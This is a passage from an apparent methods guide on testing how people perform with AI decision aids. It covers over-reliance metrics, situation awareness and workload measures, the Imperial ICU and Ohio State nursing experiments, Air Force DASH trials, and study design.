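The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that the AI's errors are mostly missed emergencies, while the mistakes it prevents are mostly needless checks. If a mistake in a case where the AI is wrong costs *k* times as much as one where it is right, the break-even rate becomes

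*e* = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45*k*).

With *k* = 2, the break-even rate is exactly 10%, so the AI in the example would bring no net benefit. With *k* = 5, it is about 4%. Evaluators should agree on the value of *k* before they see the results, because a small change in it can reverse the conclusion.

The break-even rate also depends on how well unaided operators do on the cases the AI gets wrong. If these cases are hard for people too, and unaided operators get only 10 of the 20 right, the AI's bad advice causes just two more errors, and the break-even rate rises to 50%. Evaluators therefore need to measure unaided performance on those cases.

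The 40% is also based on only twenty cases of wrong advice. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%, which alone would put the break-even rate anywhere between 13% and 32%. The formula assumes that operators catch the same share of errors however common errors are, but people tend to miss a larger share when errors are rare.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow. In the example, they followed 12 of 20, or 60%. The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject, which was 9 of 180, or 5%. The two rates need different denominators. Dividing both counts by all 200 cases would give 6% and 4.5%, which would make the two problems look about equally serious.

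When a decision has more than two options, evaluators need to count rejections of wrong advice separately from correct decisions, because a doctor who rejects a wrong dose can still choose another wrong dose. In yes-or-no decisions, an operator who rejects wrong advice is always right.

Some of the 12 operators' mistakes might have happened anyway, since operators without the AI got three of those 20 cases wrong. To find out which decisions the advice changed, researchers often ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

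Suppose the operators in the example had worked this way, with first decisions matching the unaided results, and had never changed an answer that the AI agreed with. The AI would have disagreed with 44 of their first decisions, of which 27 were wrong and 17 were right. The table applies formulas from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) to these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's advice | 183 of 200 (91.5%) |
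| Switch fraction | Disagreements in which the operator switched to the AI's answer | 27 of 44 (61%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers that the operator corrected after right advice | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that the operator kept despite wrong advice | 8 of 17 (47%) |

The agreement fraction is high mainly because the operators and the AI already agreed in 156 cases. The switch fraction leaves out those cases but combines 18 good changes of mind with nine bad ones. The last two measures separate the good changes from the bad, and show that these operators were fairly good at accepting correction but gave up more than half of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

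Researchers define over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice, which gives 9 of 17 here, or 53%, instead of 60%. This narrower definition isolates the AI's influence, but the broader one is more useful for judging safety, because a patient who receives the wrong dose is harmed whether or not the doctor would have chosen it without the AI. A test report should state which definition it uses.

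The two-step procedure can reduce over-reliance because people have to examine the case before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" (making people think before they accept advice) among the methods that have improved reliance in experiments. Doctors may think less on a ward where the recommendation appears along with the patient's record. Unless the product also asks for a decision first, evaluators should show the advice when the product would show it and measure unaided performance on comparable cases. They will not know which individual decisions the AI changed, but their overall results will be more realistic.

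### Weight of advice

For decisions about quantities, such as doses, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 mL of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 200 mL and the doctor settles on 160 mL. The weight of advice is (160 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.6, so the doctor moved 60% of the way to the AI's recommendation. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it.

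The formula's main weakness is that it omits the correct answer. The doctor's weight is 0.6 whether the patient needed 200 mL or 100 mL, although the change helps in the first case and harms in the second. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* makes the same criticism of the switch fraction. Evaluators can partly solve this by averaging the weight separately for good and bad advice and reporting how far the final doses were from the correct ones.

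The formula is also undefined when the AI's advice matches the operator's initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two nearly match, small changes produce extreme values. A doctor who starts at 198 mL, receives advice of 200 mL and ends at 204 mL has a weight of 3. Averages can mislead too, since an average weight of 0.5 may mean that every doctor compromised, or that half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

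### Situation awareness

An operator who follows bad advice may have misread the situation, or may have read it correctly and deferred to the AI anyway. Measuring situation awareness helps distinguish these cases. Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A nurse might notice that a patient's blood pressure is falling, realise that the last dose is wearing off and expect the patient to need more within minutes.

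Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests how well operators understand the situation. Evaluators stop the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the screens, ask the operator what is happening and compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 questions over six freezes of up to five minutes each, facing away from the displays so they could not look up the answers.

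That study froze the simulation at the end of each part of the flight exercise and added all the answers into one score. This made it easy to run, but operators who can predict a freeze may memorise their instrument readings just before it. A combined score also doesn't show whether operators missed a problem or saw it but failed to anticipate its effects.

Evaluators can instead ask questions while the work continues. For example, an evaluator playing a colleague might telephone to ask which patient needs attention first. In the best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators can see their screens and postpone the question until they have time. Evaluators record the answer and the delay.

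*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared the two methods. SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 94% of the studies that used it as intended, while SPAM did so in 64%. Endsley invented SAGAT and decided what counted as using it as intended. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which draws on 14 earlier reviews, the figure for all 152 SAGAT studies was 85.5%. These percentages also count a method as failing when the expected difference did not exist.

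Evidence conflicts on how much the questions disturb the work. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. Some of the earlier reviews nevertheless describe SAGAT as intrusive. With either method, a question just before a planted error may prompt the operator to check the advice.

This effect could be large for one decision but not show up in average performance. Evaluators can reduce it by freezing the simulation after the operator has responded to the planted error, and by mixing the important questions with others, as O'Hara and colleagues suggest. They can also run some sessions without freezes to check whether the questions still affect performance.

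Asking operators to rate their own awareness is much easier but less informative. Self-ratings usually correlate weakly, if at all, with how accurately operators answer factual questions, and people may rate their awareness more highly because the scenario ended well. An operator who accepted wrong advice without noticing the error has no reason to report poor awareness.

Even a good situation awareness score is a poor substitute for measuring decisions. Operators can understand a situation and still choose badly, or follow correct advice without understanding the situation. Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of only 0.26 between situation awareness and performance, so awareness accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results was −0.15 to 0.60. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents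 and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the relationship as moderate.

### Eye tracking and other sensors

An eye tracker records where operators look, in what order and for how long, without interrupting them. It can show whether a doctor looked at the patient's blood pressure before accepting a dose recommended by an AI. This is stronger evidence of checking than the doctor's own recollection.

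Eye tracking records where operators look, but they can look at a number without understanding it. It also misses what they hear, such as an alarm or a colleague's warning. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* notes that little research supports eye tracking as a measure of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes ten studies that compared it with freeze-and-ask questions, and only four of the studies found a significant correlation. Changing light makes the recordings less reliable, and the equipment can be uncomfortable for people who wear glasses.

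Combining several sensors may eventually reduce the need for freezes. *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors* (Shen, 2026) used data from 31 people who wore sensors while performing computer tasks and answered freeze-and-ask questions. Statistical models could predict from the sensor data whether awareness was high or low. Brain activity was the most useful signal, followed by eye movements. However, the models did not do significantly better than a simple baseline at predicting whether people could anticipate what would happen next, an ability operators may need to notice that the AI's advice will lead to trouble.

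### Workload

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that operators fill in after a task. They rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. To measure mental demand, for example, *Bringing usability testing to the front lines* asked nurses testing infusion pumps, "How mentally demanding was the task?" The performance scale runs from good (0) to poor (100), so a higher number always means a heavier load.

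There are two ways to calculate the total. The raw score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, operators also go through all 15 pairs of the six factors and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A factor's weight is the number of times they choose it. The ratings below are invented.

| Factor | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
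| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The raw score is 300 / 6 = 50, and the weighted score is 970 / 15 ≈ 65. Both are legitimate, but raw scores are not comparable with weighted ones. The raw version is now more common because it is quicker.

A single total can also hide changes in the individual ratings. If the AI lowers this operator's mental demand from 80 to 50 but raises frustration from 50 to 80, the raw score remains 50. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites a similar warning about combined scores, so evaluators should report all six ratings.

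The same workload score can mean different things in different studies. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviewed 19 articles that used similar computer tasks. Scores averaged 25.3 on easy versions and 62.8 on hard ones, but they ranged from 10 to 56 on the easy versions and from 45 to 77 on the hard ones, so a score of 50 could come from either. Comparing the same operators' scores with and without the AI is more informative.

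Because operators answer from memory, the beginning and end of a scenario may influence their ratings more than the middle. A brief overload when the AI gave bad advice might barely affect the score. Asking during the task would capture the overload but interrupt the work. O'Hara and colleagues describe giving operators a small extra job, such as noting certain readings when they have time. The longer they take, the busier they probably are. But the extra job also takes attention, and in a test of an AI adviser it could leave operators less time to check the advice.

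Lower workload is not always an improvement. It may mean that the AI has taken over tedious calculations, or that operators have stopped checking its output. The workload score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so evaluators need to read it alongside the over-reliance rate.

### Trust

Questionnaires about trust measure whether operators consider the system reliable or would be willing to depend on it, but their answers can differ from how much they actually rely on it. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and may have to rely on a system they do not trust. For example, a nurse with no time to calculate a dose might accept the AI's figure despite serious doubts.

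The National Academies note that there are more and more competing questionnaires and that researchers still need to establish how reliable and valid they are. Evaluators should choose a questionnaire before the test, because a developer could otherwise pick the one that makes its product look best. They should hand it out only after the last scenario, so that it does not prompt operators to do extra checking.

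Evaluators can ask operators how often they think the AI is right, both overall and in particular kinds of case, and compare the answers with its actual accuracy. This is more informative than a general trust score, which would not reveal, for example, that a doctor who correctly estimates the AI is right 90% of the time is unaware that it is wrong for one in four patients with kidney failure. Evaluators can also describe a new case and ask operators to predict what the AI will recommend and whether it will be correct.

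## Two experiments on what clinicians do when the advice is wrong

In a simulated intensive-care unit at Imperial College London, physicians stopped most of the dangerous advice an AI gave them. At Ohio State University, nursing students who saw misleading predictions about intensive-care patients largely lost the ability to tell emergencies from other cases. A hospital that knew of only one of these experiments might greatly overestimate or underestimate its staff's ability to catch an AI's errors.

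### The Imperial College simulation

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive-care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. The patient was a mannequin that they could examine. They also had a monitor with working alarms, a paper chart and a handover note with the patient's history. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave scripted answers to their questions.

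After the assessment, the physician set doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, along with four explanations. The physician set the doses again, then said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. This last question separated doses the physician merely disagreed with from doses that seemed dangerous.

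The researchers wrote the advice themselves rather than using a real model. For two of each physician's six patients, they made it unsafe by recommending far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. One patient, for example, had leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure, and the unsafe advice was to increase the vasopressor dramatically. The advice for the first patient was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the system. The researchers told them that the AI had performed well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it on new patients.

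The experiment produced 228 trials. Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (21% to 37%). Including requests for senior help raises the figure for unsafe advice to 92%. In their abstract, the researchers report this 92% alongside the 29%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because only the 92% includes requests for help.

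A senior colleague would probably have rejected the unsafe doses, so requests for a second opinion could arguably count as stopping the advice. But physicians already wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, compared with 57% after unsafe advice, so some of the requests were probably about a difficult patient, not about the AI. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). Excluding those requests, the two groups stopped unsafe advice at similar rates. The researchers suggest that some AI tools may be suitable for junior physicians only if they can consult someone senior, which a hospital would have to arrange day and night.

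Physicians failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, even though these were meant to be obviously unsafe. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, explain that they used extreme errors to find a lower bound on how often physicians follow dangerous advice. Physicians would probably fail to stop a larger share of more plausible errors.

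The 29% of safe recommendations that physicians stopped matters too, because most of the advice from a useful system will be safe. Suppose a system gives dangerous advice once in 50 recommendations, and physicians respond as they did in the simulation. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 17 of the 20 dangerous ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only about one stop in 18 would prevent a dangerous dose. In practice they would probably catch fewer than 17, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. Many of the other stops would do little harm, because the physicians' own first doses for the same patient varied widely, and a physician who refuses one reasonable dose may give another. Still, a hospital that bought the system to make treatment more consistent would lose part of that benefit.

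The AI also had some influence that physicians' decisions to stop a recommendation don't show. Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of trials after seeing the advice. On average, unsafe advice shifted the vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute and safe advice by 0.01. For fluid, the average shift was 40 mL an hour after unsafe advice and 80 mL an hour after safe advice. These averages are hard to compare because the unsafe doses were often far from what physicians would normally give. The weight of advice, which adjusts for that distance, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

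For one of the two unsafe patients, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians (5%), both junior, switched from stopping the dangerous recommendation to accepting it. With so few physicians, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The nurse spoke when persuasion was hardest, after the physician had set two doses and announced a decision. A respected consultant who praised the AI before the physician had examined the patient might be much more persuasive. The researchers believe that a short briefing on the AI's benefits, limits and legal position could have kept those two physicians from switching, but they did not test one.

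### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran and colleagues report that the physicians' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Physicians did not look significantly more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the chart or monitor to find out why the advice might be wrong.

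The four explanations were a statement of how much better the model rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death, the five pieces of patient data that counted most, and the three past cases that had most influenced the model. Developers hope that a physician who reads such an explanation will notice when it does not fit the patient and reject the dose. These physicians rejected most of the unsafe doses without clearly paying more attention to the explanations. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they probably just compared the AI's dose with their own.

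The experiment is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but 19 physicians were too few to show whether this difference was due to chance. The explanations for each patient were also the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so the experiment could not show whether an explanation that exposed the model's mistake would have helped. Nagendran and colleagues note that a better test would need six groups, one for each combination of safe or unsafe advice with a good, poor or missing explanation.

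Asking the physicians would have given a more favorable picture. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of individual explanations did not correlate with how often they had looked at each one.

### The Ohio State nursing experiment

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Most of the students were undergraduates, and they joined through a course-related activity, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Their task was to monitor patients remotely. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases, with vital signs, laboratory results and basic patient details, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high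 ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

Participants worked under four conditions. In the first, they had no AI. In the second, a solid red bar showed the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. In the third, the AI annotated data as relevant but gave no estimate. The fourth combined the estimate with the annotations.

When the predictions were most correct, participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse. A fall of more than 100% would be impossible if the researchers had counted correct answers, because nobody can lose more correct answers than they started with. Instead, they measured how far the AI moved people's concern, and compared this with the gap in concern between emergency and non-emergency patients when people worked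 alone:

change in performance = shift in concern in the right direction / gap in concern without AI.

Suppose that, without AI, nurses' average concern is 7 for emergency patients and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency patient by 3 points, to 4, performance has fallen by 100%, and they are no more worried about that patient than about a typical stable one. A fall of 120% lowers concern by 3.6 points, to 3.4, so they are less worried about the emergency patient than about a typical stable one. An improvement of 60% would raise concern about the emergency patient from 7 to 8.8.

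The annotations did not protect participants from a misleading prediction, even when the data on the screen did not support that prediction. Rayo told the university that the red bar "swept everything else away". Annotations alone, like predictions, helped when they were good and harmed when they were poor, but their effect was weaker.

Misleading predictions from the algorithm led nurses to misjudge patients they would have had little trouble with alone. A developer who compared only the nurses' and the algorithm's separate results might have expected the nurses to make up for the algorithm's errors, because nurses working alone easily judged some of the patients the algorithm did poorly on.

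Morey and colleagues conclude from further analyses that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. They argue that the AI had changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. The distinction matters to designers because an instruction to try harder would not correct a change in how people think about the patient. But it is hard to establish from ratings of concern, since a participant who skims the chart may give the same rating as one who reads it but interprets it in light of the prediction.

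Rayo said the large number of participants gave the team high confidence in the findings, as most of the laboratory's studies have only 20 to 30. Data from 462 people give precise estimates for these ten patients but support much weaker conclusions about other patients. Only a few of the ten could have had badly misleading predictions, and something about those few may have made them unusually easy to misread. The 12 licensed nurses are also too few to show how nurses in general would respond.

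### Joint activity testing

The experiment used joint activity testing, a method the Ohio State laboratory developed in 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as evaluating the joint performance of people and machine as the challenge to them increases. Evaluators first collect cases that range from routine to very difficult and include strong, mediocre and poor AI output. Operators work through the cases, and the evaluators plot their performance against case difficulty or the quality of the AI's output to see how steeply it falls. A steep fall means the team is brittle, with performance that collapses under pressure instead of declining gradually.

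The formula for joint accuracy treats advice as either right or wrong. Joint activity testing allows for degrees of error, which suits an AI that gives probabilities. If a patient is about to collapse, a predicted risk of 40% is misleading, but less so than one of 5%.

The invented figures below show why the slope can matter more than the average. They give the percentage of correct decisions nurses make with two versions of a monitoring tool.

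| Quality of the AI's output | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 96% | 86% |
| Mediocre | 84% | 76% |
| Poor | 42% | 60% |
| Average of the three | 74% | 74% |
| Fall from strong to poor | 54 points | 26 points |

The averages are identical, but poor output reduces nurses' accuracy much more with design A. If nurses alone are right 75% of the time, poor output lowers their accuracy by 33 percentage points with design A and by 15 with design B.

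Which design is better depends on more than the slope. Suppose that in use the output is strong 80% of the time, mediocre 15% and poor 5%. Nurses would then be right in 91.5% of cases with design A and 83.2% with design B. Design B would be better only if a mistake after poor output did about ten times as much harm as any other mistake. That could be true if the AI tends to fail on the sickest patients.

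Morey and Rayo say they designed the method partly to help evaluators anticipate scenarios outside the test. If performance falls steadily as cases get harder, evaluators can extend the line to estimate performance in even harder cases. This can warn them of likely problems, but it is risky to treat a good result as reassurance, because a team that copes with every tested case may fail suddenly on a slightly harder one. Evaluators must also rank the cases by something other than how well the operators did, such as the number of simultaneous problems, because ranking by performance would make the line slope downwards whatever the design.

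Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing* says the laboratory had applied the method in four fields by October 2021. The university's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, which promotes the method for commercial use, lists defence, aviation and manufacturing among the possible applications. In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024), an outside reviewer, calls the method a valuable framework and the laboratory's results promising but not yet definitive. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm and require considerable expertise. They are developing software and a guide to simplify the tests.

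They also call testing people and AI together "the only reliable method for predicting real-world impacts". The nursing experiment supports a weaker claim, that testing the algorithm alone can miss a serious problem. To establish the stronger claim, researchers would have to compare test results with what later happened in hospitals that used the same tools.

### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Imperial's main result is a yes-or-no decision about whether a dose was too dangerous to give, while Ohio State's is a shift along a scale. A nurse whose concern drops from 9 to 6 has moved a long way in the wrong direction but might still call a doctor, and a physician who refuses a dangerous dose may still have moved their own dose towards it. Comparing 83% with 120% therefore cannot show how much more resistant the physicians were. The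 comparison would have been fairer if the nurses had decided whether to call for help.

Imperial also asked its physicians directly whether they would stop the advice. This prompted them to consider the danger and let them refuse without effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. On a real ward, rejecting an AI's dose might mean entering a new prescription and explaining it to a colleague.

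#### How obvious the errors were

The errors in the Imperial experiment were probably easier to recognise than those shown to the nurses. Before the experiment, the researchers tried the cases on other intensive-care doctors, who agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. Physicians know roughly what dose is normal, so an extreme dose looks wrong by itself, but a nurse has to form an opinion of the patient before a predicted risk of 10% can look wrong.

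However, the Ohio State participants could assess some of those patients well without help, and the most misleading predictions did the most damage. An error can evidently be large without being obvious to the recipient. Neither experiment isolates this influence. The Imperial experiment had no mild errors to compare with its extreme ones. The errors in the Ohio State experiment varied in size, but over only ten patients, and none was an implausible dose.

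*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a newer experiment, suggests that clinicians can adopt poor plans they would rarely choose alone. One version of the AI listed options to consider. When the options were good, 57.2% of clinicians shown them chose one, compared with 29.7% of clinicians without AI. When the options were poor, 17.8% chose one, compared with 1.8% without AI. The two increases did not differ significantly, so the researchers found no clear sign that clinicians discounted the poor options.

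Another version listed options to avoid. Its correct warnings against poor plans made almost no difference, because few clinicians chose those plans anyway. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of clinicians choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The clearest effect of the warnings in this experiment was to deter clinicians from choosing good treatment, which is a reason not to assume that warnings are safer than other kinds of advice.

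#### Committing to a judgement first

Every physician at Imperial chose a dose before seeing the AI's. Choosing first can reduce over-reliance, and it may have given the physicians a reason to defend their own choice. This may be the most important difference between the two experiments, but no group at Imperial saw the advice first, so we cannot tell how much choosing first contributed. In their essay, Morey and colleagues do not say whether participants rated each patient before seeing the prediction, how much time they had, or what they had heard about the algorithm's accuracy. We therefore cannot determine the effect of any of these conditions by comparing the two experiments.

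#### Time pressure

The Imperial physicians could take as long as they liked, and those with eye-tracking data spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each patient. The researchers acknowledge that a real unit has competing demands that their simulation could not reproduce. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment that varied time pressure in computer-assisted pathology. The AI generally improved performance, and the harm from time pressure was less evident with its help than without it. Clear automation bias, meaning errors that were unlikely without the AI's input, occurred at a rate of about 7%. These errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but there were so few that the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Participants under pressure did seem to follow the AI's wrong output more closely. This gives some reason to expect that hurried physicians would end up closer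 to an unsafe dose, but no basis for predicting how many more would accept one.

#### Expertise

Expertise may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments. One tested practising intensive-care physicians and the other mostly undergraduates, but the groups also had different professions, tasks and advice. In the Imperial experiment, junior and senior physicians stopped unsafe advice at similar rates, although 38 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In the Ohio State experiment, Morey and colleagues accounted for clinical experience in their analysis, and they argue that it does not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Their experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it is a limited test of that claim.

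Research on mammography shows that experts can fail badly too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestions were right and 19.8% when they were wrong, while the most experienced did so 82.3% and 45.5% of the time. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by almost 37 percentage points, so expertise alone is unlikely to explain why Imperial's physicians did so well.

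Physicians can also be slow to recognise a faulty system after seeing evidence against it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly divided into those highly sensitive to a drug and those less sensitive. Both groups responded equally to treatment, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the results. Imperial's physicians saw each patient only once and never learned the outcome, so that experiment cannot show whether they would have got better at judging the AI over time.

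#### What people were told about the AI

Imperial's briefing included a mild warning that nobody had evaluated the AI on new patients. Every physician heard it, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. Warnings about possible errors reduced the AI's influence on people's mistakes. Imperial's warning may therefore have helped its physicians, though doctors who know how to treat sepsis have much more knowledge to rely on than people judging samples from an invented disease.

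A single larger experiment could separate several of these explanations. Researchers could randomly vary whether clinicians choose a dose before or after they see the advice, whether the wrong advice is extreme or plausible, and whether there is a time limit. These three factors make eight combinations, so Imperial's 76 trials with unsafe advice would provide fewer than ten for each.

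## Study design, sample size and the effects of repeated use

A hospital may find that its nurses choose the right dose in 89% of cases with a new AI adviser. To judge whether the adviser is worth having, the hospital also needs to know how well the nurses would have done without it, how much of the difference could be luck, and whether they would do as well after months of use. The answers depend on how evaluators set up the comparison.

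### The comparisons a test needs

A complete test has up to four conditions, which researchers call arms. The figures below are invented.

| Arm | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 80% |
| Nurses with the dosing calculator they use now | 88% |
| Nurses with the new AI | 89% |
| New AI alone | 92% |

A developer who tested only the first and third arms would report a gain of nine percentage points, but a hospital that already has the calculator would gain only one point. Nurses with the AI also do worse than the AI alone, which is the last arm, so they must be turning good advice into wrong decisions more often than they correct bad advice. The last arm takes little extra work because evaluators can run the same cases through the model without booking any nurses. Chatbots are an exception because their answers depend on what people type.

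All the arms need equivalent cases, the same information and time limits, and the same scoring.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas with working air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The series is called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the series, says a baseline is needed because a new capability "has got to be measured against something". The published results show that the right comparison is hard to get.

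*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, held in April. Four companies and a military coding team wrote software that recommended battlefield actions, such as attacks, rescues and resupply. The battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then similar scenarios with the new software. Their average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been, and the software made errors about as often as people did.

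Everyone used the new software second, after practising on a similar scenario. Practice is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could easily produce a small gain in accuracy. The developers also changed their tools during the event in response to operators' comments, which is sensible in a developmental test but means the results don't apply to any single version of the tools.

The second experiment, in July and August, covered choosing a weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that evaluators compared crews working alone with crews using the software. However, most of the published figures describe the software's output: recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times more options than human-only teams, and accuracy on a par with people's.

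Major General Robert Claude gave a more modest account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the software's options were unworkable. In cloudy weather, for example, it might pair a target with a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor. Crews have to find and discard such options, which uses up some of the time saved. The time until a crew has a checked plan would therefore be a better measure than the time until the software's first answer.

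In the third experiment, in September, people took about 19 minutes to draw up plans, of which 48% were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97% of its plans were valid. Henley gives no figure for plans that operators made with the tools, the result that matters most for decision support. One lieutenant who took part called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. A third arm, in which operators worked with the tools, could have shown how good the finished plans were and how long operators took to complete them.

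The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, so it probably owes something to luck. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gives other caveats. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and gave them an hour to solve them. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the text in the briefing package for its software, so the AI was much better prepared than the operators.

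Two follow-ups in 2026 did not settle the matter. In May, the Air Force combined tools from the earlier experiments. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed almost an hour for one task and, a week later, could complete five or six in that time with the software. By then the team had also practiced for a week, and the developers had been improving the software throughout. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment that compared baseline runs with runs using companies' software, but gives no performance figures.

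### Separate groups, crossovers and many readers

The simplest way to avoid order effects is to randomly assign some operators to work with the AI and others to work without it. Each operator works in only one condition, so experience in one cannot affect performance in the other. Operators differ in ability, however, so evaluators need many of them.

In a crossover, every operator works both with and without the AI, and half start with it. Each operator is compared with themselves, which removes most of the differences in ability. If *r* is the correlation between operators' scores with and without the AI, a crossover needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many operators as a study with separate groups to reach the same precision. With a correlation of 0.6, 20 operators in a crossover provide as much precision as 100 split between separate groups.

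The weakness of a crossover is that the first arm can affect the second. Drug researchers wait between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body, but waiting does not reliably break a habit, so an operator who has just stopped using the AI may perform differently from one who has never used it.

Research on medical images often uses a design in which many readers judge many cases. Each radiologist reads every scan both with and without the AI, usually weeks apart so that they forget the scans. The result then depends on which readers took part and on which scans they read. Suppose the AI's benefit varies between readers with standard deviation σ<sub>r</sub> and between cases with standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub>, and σ<sub>e</sub> covers the remaining variation. With *R* readers and *C* cases, the standard error of the average benefit is

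√(σ<sub>r</sub>²/*R* + σ<sub>c</sub>²/*C* + σ<sub>e</sub>²/(*RC*)).

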